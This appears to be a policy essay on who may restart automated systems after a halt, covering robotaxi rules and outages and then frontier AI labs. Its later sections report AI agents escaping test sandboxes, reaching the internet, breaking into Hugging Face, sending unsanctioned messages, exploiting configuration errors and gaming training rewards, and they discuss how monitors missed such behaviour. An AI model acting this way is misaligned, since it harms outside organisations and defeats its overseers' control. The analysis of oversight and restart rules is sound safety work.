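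If the safety plan relies on a remote operator, the same regulation requires cameras that show the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings. The operator sees more than a railway signaller does, but only what the cameras cover. Passengers must also be able to call the operator, who must be able to open a powered door.

### Who may release the vehicle?

Germany has the strictest rule. Section 14 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the regulation that accompanies the Act, requires the supervisor to investigate what triggered the minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary before ending it. The result must be recorded. This small post-trip review also identifies false trips, which could help the manufacturer reduce them.

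If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the vehicle manually until somebody has permanently fixed the defect. As an exception, the operator must immediately remove a vehicle from the road if it endangers or obstructs traffic where it stands, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

The supervisor needs an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence. Assistants may do some of the work if they have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

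The European Union regulation requires less, allowing a vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition once either a human operator or "self-checks" by the driving system confirm that the cause has gone. Self-checks are sensible after a lost radio link, since the software can detect when the link is back. They are much weaker if the vehicle stopped because the software misinterpreted its sensor data, because the same software must then detect its own error.

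The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment made in March 2026, left that rule unchanged but added others for cars that park themselves. Such a car may leave the minimal risk condition if a driver takes over. If a brief positioning error only makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, it may carry on without entering that condition. This in effect lets the software dismiss one kind of false trip, but only in car parks and at no more than 30 km/h.

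In June 2026, UN vehicle regulators adopted rules on automated driving that will require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems and to continuously monitor how their vehicles perform (UN News, 2026). The part that covers vehicle approvals, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July.

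The draft leaves the remote worker's job unclear. It refers to remote roles 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The proposal asks regulators to distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the next version. Without those distinctions, it is hard to write a rule on who may release a stopped vehicle or to say who is responsible for the move, because someone who approves a manoeuvre has different information and control from someone who steers.

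California has mainly regulated whole fleets. A company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and its driverless cars need a communication link to remote staff, but the company has largely set its own procedure for releasing a stopped car. Starting in July 2026, a state law signed in 2024 also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct them away. But a car already waiting for a remote worker's answer cannot leave until it gets one.

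### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A power cut shortly before Christmas put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Future Transport-News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

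The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Groups of cars stood at dark intersections with passengers inside, and Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

The arithmetic of such a backlog is simple. Suppose, as an illustration, that a company has 1,000 cars on the road, that each needs help 1% of the time, and that they need it independently of one another. On average

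1,000 × 0.01 = 10

cars need help at any moment, and the number rarely goes above 20. Twenty remote workers would seem ample. Now suppose that one event makes all 1,000 cars ask at once and each answer takes two minutes. The last car waits

1,000 × 2 / 20 = 100 minutes.

Power cuts, software faults and network failures all stop many cars at once. A company that staffs for ordinary days will then have far too few people to get them moving again, even if it has never had a backlog.

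To get approval for an operating area under German law, the owner must show that a supervisor can release manoeuvres at all times, and the authority must revoke the approval if that is no longer assured. But section 14 sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, and the Act does not require anyone to watch a vehicle continuously. An owner could presumably meet the requirement on paper with too few supervisors to handle a citywide power cut.

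More staff would not have solved everything in San Francisco. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Workers may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if each worker sees only one car's request at a time. Someone has to look at the whole street, as a railway signaller looks at a whole section of track.

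Waymo temporarily suspended its service. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. The company decided when to resume and did not need a regulator's approval. It restarted service the next day, by which time most of the affected customers had electricity again. After resuming, Waymo announced a software update that tells the cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark traffic signals with fewer confirmations. Restarting before this fix was reasonable because the condition that had caused the backlog was largely over.

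The update is harder to judge. Fewer questions mean shorter queues, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that many confirmations were unnecessary. But Waymo's total does not separate crossings that a person confirmed from those the software made alone, so it is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be without the checks.

### When the stopped car is the hazard

At a later city hearing, officials described how stationary Waymo cars had obstructed the emergency services. At least three did so, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Stationary cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electricity company's equipment that had started the power cut. Waymo was slow to answer its hotline for emergency crews because the same surge had overloaded it. City officials and the company agreed that they relied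 too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

Leaving a stopped vehicle where it is can do far more harm than losing a company some fares. A car in a quiet side street can wait for a careful investigation with little harm, but if a car is blocking an ambulance, moving it slowly under supervision is usually better than leaving it there. Germany's exception for vehicles that endanger traffic allows such a move, provided somebody is available to remove the vehicle.

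A worse stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, where the internet company Baidu had more than 1,000 Apollo Go robotaxis. Many of them halted from 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, apparently because a system failure had triggered their safety stops, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped.

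A passenger named Lu was stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. His calls from the back-seat screen cut off automatically, and he eventually got through on an ordinary phone line, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. GDN Online noted that the doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic. The police said nobody was hurt. Videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis from behind, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

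Stopping in the lane is easy to do by design. The European Union regulation aims for braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure. From 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, a vehicle braking at that rate stops in

13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 24 metres.

The vehicle usually has to keep driving for longer to get off a busy road, so its sensors and steering must still work. UN Regulation No. 157, an older UNECE rule for cars that keep themselves in lane with a driver on board, permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its emergency stop, which gives it a chance of reaching the hard shoulder.

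Regulators may not hear about vehicles that stop in unsafe places. The draft UN text required manufacturers to report a failure to reach the stopped state, but not a stop in an unsafe location, a term the draft did not define. The engineering body SAE pointed this out in April 2026, and its *ADS* (2026) proposed revising that part of the text. Without a revision, a car that halts on an elevated road could count as having stopped successfully.

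The police blamed a "system failure" the next day, but the investigation was still open (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). That description does not show whether the fault was in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers, so it gives no basis for judging when the fleet could safely return. The early reports gave no restart criteria and named nobody responsible for applying them. A few weeks later Beijing suspended new approvals for autonomous vehicles (Gioino, 2026), which limits growth but does not determine whether the cars already in Wuhan are fit to run.

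### Cruise, October 2023: moving again too soon

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired to investigate concluded that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

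A rule on leaving the minimal risk condition would probably not have helped, because the car was still trying to reach it. The European Union's rule on accidents has the same gap. It prevents a vehicle from resuming normal operation after a crash until an operator or the vehicle's self-checks confirm that it is in a safe state, but it also requires the vehicle to aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre, which can involve moving. The factory rules are a better model because they require someone or something to establish that nobody is in the danger zone before anything moves.

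The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed DMV staff the day after the accident ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video.

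A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. The employees had known about the dragging but had not mentioned it aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. Whether Cruise had intended to deceive hardly mattered for the restart decision, because the DMV had no inspectors at the scene and depended on the company's recordings, much as the signaller at Wootton Bassett depended on the driver.

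The suspension had no fixed end. The DMV told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement and said it would not approve the application until the department was satisfied. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change how the software responded to a collision. The recall addressed the DMV's first reason for the suspension, but no software update could address the second, because the DMV had to be able to trust the evidence that the update worked.

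Cruise resumed driving in a few cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but never regained its driverless permits in California. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report about the accident with federal safety regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension may have been only part of the reason.

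## What happens now when an AI agent or its developer halts?

When an AI agent stops partway through a task, the user who wants the task done can usually tell it to continue without giving a reason. When a developer stops testing or training a model, the developer also decides when to resume. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both halted work in the summer of 2026 after models under test entered other organisations' computer systems. Both companies published a good deal about what they fixed before resuming, but their accounts don't name anyone who approved the restart. Laws in Europe and the United States mostly require a report of a serious incident, not permission to resume.

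### When the user decides alone

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and visiting websites, and often stops to ask for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause before running a command and ask the user to allow it. The user can approve just that command or commands of that kind from then on. Either way, a single keystroke restarts the work, as it did on the Therac-25.

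Some agents stop because they reach a limit. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets a developer cap the number of steps or the amount of money a task may use. When an agent reaches the cap, the developer can resume the same session with a higher cap. That is sensible if the task was just long, but it also lets a stuck agent keep spending money.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations as a last resort with persistently abusive users. The user cannot add to the ended conversation but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message.

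Safety monitors are the closest thing AI agents have to an automatic safety shutdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one for Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions, and stops activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before continuing. If another company's software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task simply stops. The stricter rule makes sense because there may be nobody watching.

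The user is often a good person to ask, because they know, for example, whether a folder the agent is about to delete matters. But the user also wants the work finished and may not understand the command on the screen. False alarms make this worse, and OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 tasks in a million would do something harmful. The monitor stops 95 of them, along with 0.5% of the harmless tasks, or about 5,000. The chance that a given stop is justified is then

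95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

A user who always pressed "continue" would be right 98 times out of 100, but would let through every harmful task the monitor had caught.

Claude Code has an "auto mode" that asks the user for approval less often. A separate model checks each proposed action and blocks those it judges dangerous, and the agent then looks for another way to do the job. When Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026, the agent had to stop and go back to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This resembles the lockout on a power line's recloser, which stops trying to restore power after a set number of failed attempts.

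In all these cases, the user makes the final decision. This is reasonable when the agent works on the user's own files, because the user bears the loss if something goes wrong. The justification is much weaker when the agent can send messages or reach other people's computers. Unlike the clearing firm behind a blocked trading firm, the people an AI agent might harm have no say in whether it resumes.

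### Pause terms in the developers' frameworks

The leading developers publish frameworks that specify which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

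An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation to management, which makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's report on the April 2025 version. All of these people work for the developer, much as everyone who reviewed a trip at Salem worked for the reactor's owner.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. It decided on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to better-protected computers.

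OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had a good reason, since most of the document dated from 2023. But restart criteria are most useful when people write them before a system is waiting to restart. A company that revises its criteria during a pause can make them stricter, as OpenAI seems to have done, or can choose criteria it already meets.

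The framework also has a gap, because its levels depend on what a model can do, while the July incidents concerned what models did during tests. OpenAI noted in August that the model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. The rule on safeguards during development would therefore probably not have applied to that model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under a February 2026 rewrite, the company no longer makes this promise unilaterally and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a written safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate, before the release of a model with certain dangerous abilities. Both policies mainly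 cover whether to go ahead with a more capable model. Deciding whether to resume work after a failure also requires evidence about what went wrong.

### OpenAI's first restart, July 2026

Early in July, heavy activity by AI agents disabled one of OpenAI's internal servers. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its security team fixed a known vulnerability, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity tests were running again by 8 July.

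That same day, agents regained internet access, which the tests were supposed to block. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July, about 11 days after the restart, when a security alert led its staff to investigate.

OpenAI admits that it did not yet understand the wider implications when it resumed. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages it was not supposed to, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant these incidents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

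OpenAI repaired the server, but the more important failure was that agents could get out of the isolated environments meant to contain them. Salem's managers made much the same mistake in 1983. Rebuilding OpenAI's server also erased the agents' messages from it, so anyone who looked there afterwards would have found less cause for concern.

The server had failed under the load and no protective device had stopped the tests, which may explain why nobody treated the restart as a safety decision. A rule that requires a review only after an automatic trip would not have applied here, or at Enbridge, where a scheduled shutdown hid a burst pipeline.

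### Restarting one workload at a time

OpenAI was much more careful the second time. It immediately paused research runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately for each workload whether it could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the better-protected environments. (Alignment is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.)

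The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, which in this case could involve tools and computer networks. The company kept the largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour, much as the LHC uses a probe bunch.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. A few days later, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It had quarantined the model mainly responsible for the break-in and did not restart it with the rest.

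The new requirements included stronger isolation and continuous monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The expense seems worthwhile, because a later test on records of the incident showed that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

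If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because an unexplained alarm leads to a stop. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up something concerning, so an agent could keep working for up to

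30 + 30 = 60 minutes

even if everyone kept to the limits.

OpenAI's rule, like Enbridge's ten-minute rule, relies on staff to enforce it. They may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive run, and will presumably see many false alarms. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe alerts shut the work down automatically.

The rule for stopping is much more specific than the rule for restarting. In late August, OpenAI said it was improving its incident response, including by clarifying "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but it did not say who that would be. The following month, Fortune (2026) quoted the company's assurance that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". This rules out an AI system authorizing a restart but does not identify who can.

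### A second pause in September

OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, because a research model had exploited a mistake in the system's configuration and reached the internet to a limited extent. It resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. That was 34 days after the large run restarted in August.

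During the second pause, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. One was in a widely used data-compression tool, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

This was a strong restart test because it attacked the protection directly instead of only checking that the last fault was gone. But OpenAI had also tested its research environments by attacking them during the first pause, and a model still got out in September. The search was worth doing, since it found several flaws that were then fixed, but it doesn't show how many remain. Better evidence would be a steady fall in the number of new flaws found in each round, with equally capable agents searching equally hard. That would give some reason to think that few were left.

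It would be unfair to call the August restart reckless, because OpenAI says it contained the September incident, and the access was limited. But the repeat, like the second trip of a power line, was a reason to investigate more closely before the next attempt, and OpenAI appears to have done so.

### Anthropic resumed before it had finished its assessment

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing records on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, as soon as they found signs that models might have reached the internet. They identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic stopped the tests on a suspicion and established the facts afterwards, as the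 earlier industries recommend.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic restarted its internal tests in stages. Before resuming them, the company built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and searched the records of recent tests for escapes. The search found several configuration errors that models had used, though without harming outside systems. Anthropic was still correcting these errors when it announced on 31 August that the tests were running again.

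The three incidents had all happened in environments that an outside company ran, so Anthropic also asked its external testers to commit to a set of practices. Among them were the following:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The instructions tell the model which systems and actions are out of bounds.
- A monitor follows the model throughout, and ends the exercise if it goes beyond those bounds.
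- Testers confirm beforehand that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it.

Anthropic had also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks still needed human review and others needed an improved classifier. These restart criteria are useful because they are specific to each task, so one unfinished review does not hold up everything else.

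ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* pointed out that the investigation was still going on. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records, some 3,400 times as many as before, and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in the most worrying case. Under the NRC's guidelines for reactors, an unexplained root cause would have sent the restart to a review committee.

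Restarting was still defensible if the new protection worked. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolating them does not require knowing why a model misbehaves. CERN used much the same reasoning when it kept running the LHC for years with dust in the beam pipe.

But the protection has to be very good, because the underlying problem remains. Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If a monitor blocked 99% of such actions, the newer models' rate would fall to

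0.30 × 0.01 = 0.3%.

The 99% figure is invented, and the multiplication assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that the monitor misses harmful actions at random. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that its environment wasn't real. Two monitors could also fail together, as Salem's two breakers did.

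### Going back to an earlier copy

AI developers, unlike a reactor's owner, can restart from a copy saved before the trouble began. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was finding ways to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from an earlier copy. This works only if staff can tell when the problem started. If the behaviour had begun a week before anyone noticed it, going back three days would not have removed it.

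In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults and required every repaired task to pass a new certification before being used again. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic flags as false alarms, leaving flawed tasks in training too long. At Marshall, too, calling an alarm false removed a check that would otherwise have applied. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

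### Outside reviewers without a veto

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to investigate the July incident. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints part of their report. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the first security response on 5 July and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

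The reviewers examined how the agents had behaved and worked together, not whether OpenAI was ready to resume. They published their findings on 26 August, two days before the large training run restarted. OpenAI does not mention their agreement among its conditions for resuming.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. But Anthropic signed it after most of the work had resumed, so the investigation could not have prevented a premature restart in August, though it may well improve later decisions.

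Outside reviewers can find faults the company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, BNN Bloomberg reported, but they had not verified the fixes. Unlike the NRC, which could keep North Anna shut, METR and Redwood could only publish their findings.

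Competition makes it harder for a company to wait for such a review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both developers were slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping. Anthropic has called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow the whole industry. A company that pauses alone is the only one delayed, and it may fall behind a less careful rival. Even so, both companies accepted delays of several weeks in 2026 without being ordered to.

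### A suspension that only the government could lift

In one recent case, a developer could not decide for itself whether to suspend or restore access to its models. The US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June 2026 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

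Customers soon pressed for the suspension to end. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration, arguing that the order kept the best models from people who needed them to find and fix security flaws. Hospitals had been in a similar position when the Chalk River reactor stopped producing isotopes.

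The order restricted access to finished models and did not follow a protective stop, so it is a poor guide to how a government would judge a restart after an accident. But it shows that a government can take the decision away from a developer.

### What the law requires before resuming

Under the European Union's AI Act, the person overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The Act has no rule on who may restart it.

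After a serious incident, the company that supplied the system must investigate and report, normally within 15 days. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their approval. This rule would have been useful at Salem, where a well-meant repair destroyed the evidence. The requirements for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

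Separate rules in the EU AI Act have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including by requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. That could keep a model off the European market until the Commission was satisfied. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before release, so it is unclear how far these powers would apply to a halted test or training run.

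US states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers, so a developer might not have to report a model that broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone.

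New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the general deadline to 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to get the state's approval before resuming. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could examine how a company handled a restart, but probably months after it happened.

California's law may still affect restarts indirectly. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and allows the state to seek penalties if they don't follow their own published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on investigating such incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk. If a developer specified in such a framework who may approve a restart and what that person must know first, California could seek penalties if the company broke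 those rules.

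## How should restart authority work for AI systems that halt themselves?

Who may restart an AI system should probably depend on what its halt revealed. Software can safely restart the system after a lost connection, and the operator can usually clarify a confusing instruction. If a safeguard has failed, someone other than the operator should be able to block the restart. Waiting for a regulator seems justified only after serious harm or a serious breach outside the organisation. No AI developer is known to have set up this whole arrangement, but researchers have proposed parts of it since 2023.

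### Two proposals from 2023

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", in which developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers pause related work once notified. The developers then study the ability, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, share a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or face a legal duty to pause. In every version, a developer that finds a problem falls less far behind by pausing, because its rivals pause too. But one false alarm can stop several companies. Alaga and Schuett also warn that competitors who agree to pause together may break antitrust law. Because the trigger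 is what a model can do, the scheme would miss an agent that misbehaves using abilities that were already known.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the response to an incident involving a model already in use into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and finally recovery and follow-up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the possible corrections, which range from restricting particular users or features to shutting the model down. Developers also need thresholds for using these corrections.

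A developer could also restart a model partially, for a few trusted users or without internet access, and widen its use as evidence comes in.

### Four possible answers

The simplest answer is to let the user or operator decide, using criteria written before the halt. Operators know what the agent was supposed to be doing and can respond within minutes. If the agent works only on their own files, they also bear any loss from a bad restart. Written criteria make it harder for them to rationalize restarting. Anthropic applied something similar to its own staff in spring 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic reported that each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and that most had done so by early summer. But the company wrote those criteria and judged the results itself, and an operator who wants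 a job finished has the same conflict of interest.

A second person or an outside evaluator could therefore have the right to block a restart. The reviewer could not order one, and the people who know the system would still run it. The best reviewer may be whoever would be harmed if the restart went wrong, such as the clearing firm that must consent before a blocked trading firm returns. For an AI agent, that could be the owner of a database the agent can change. However, a reviewer who isn't accountable for delays may block too many restarts.

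Restarts after incidents above a set severity could require a regulator's approval. A regulator can compel answers and hold every developer to the same rule, so a careful company need not fall behind a careless one. No regulator routinely has this power over AI, because current laws mostly require reports. The threshold would have to depend on events that can be confirmed from records, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers or disabling its own monitor. A reactor's pressure limit works for the same reason, since operators can check whether the pressure exceeded it. The cause would make a poor trigger because it may stay unknown for months.

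It also matters that official review is triggered by a breach rather than by an automatic halt. If every halt led to months of review, developers would have a strong reason to make their monitors less sensitive. With review limited to breaches, a developer avoids it when the monitor stops the agent in time.

Finally, low-stakes halts could end without a person's approval. Agents often stop because a service is busy or another program has locked a file. Asking a person to approve each restart would mostly teach people to press "continue" without checking. Restarting immediately is better than inspecting first if the agent can do nothing irreversible. Ordinary software must be able to confirm that the cause is gone, for example that the connection is back, and the model's own report that it is ready is not enough. There should be a limit on restart attempts, as there is for a power line's recloser,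 and a separate program should count them.

These answers are compatible if each applies to a different kind of halt:

| What the halt revealed | Who could release the system |
|---|---|
| A passing outside condition, with nothing irreversible at stake | Software, a limited number of times |
| A doubt about the task, with the safeguards working | The operator, under written criteria |
| Unexplained behaviour or a failed safeguard | The operator, unless a reviewer blocks it |
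| Serious harm or a breach outside the organisation | An outside authority |

Someone still has to classify each halt, and that person can avoid a review by choosing a milder category, as Enbridge's staff did at Marshall. If it is unclear which row applies, the stricter one should apply.

### Could the embedded evaluators block a restart?

Outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised them continuing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge, under which evaluators verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the models and their training. The pledge does not mention letting evaluators approve or block anything.

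Six people from METR, the evaluation organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, became independent evaluators at Anthropic in October. The company cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be expert in testing advanced models and hold no equity in the company they assess.

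Anthropic can still remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions.

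In an earlier review, by contrast, Anthropic could veto the whole text but redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's own report. Evaluators with deeper access will see more that a company wants to keep secret. Keeping that material secret would matter less for a restart, because a reviewer who can block it does not need to persuade the public. However, the public would have to take the reviewer's judgment largely on trust.

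OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR is to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to saved copies of the model and to monitoring records. A restart reviewer would need similar access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

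Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this restriction in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The restriction could matter in a restart dispute. An OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access before the July break-in, and an outsider would most likely learn of something like that by talking to employees.

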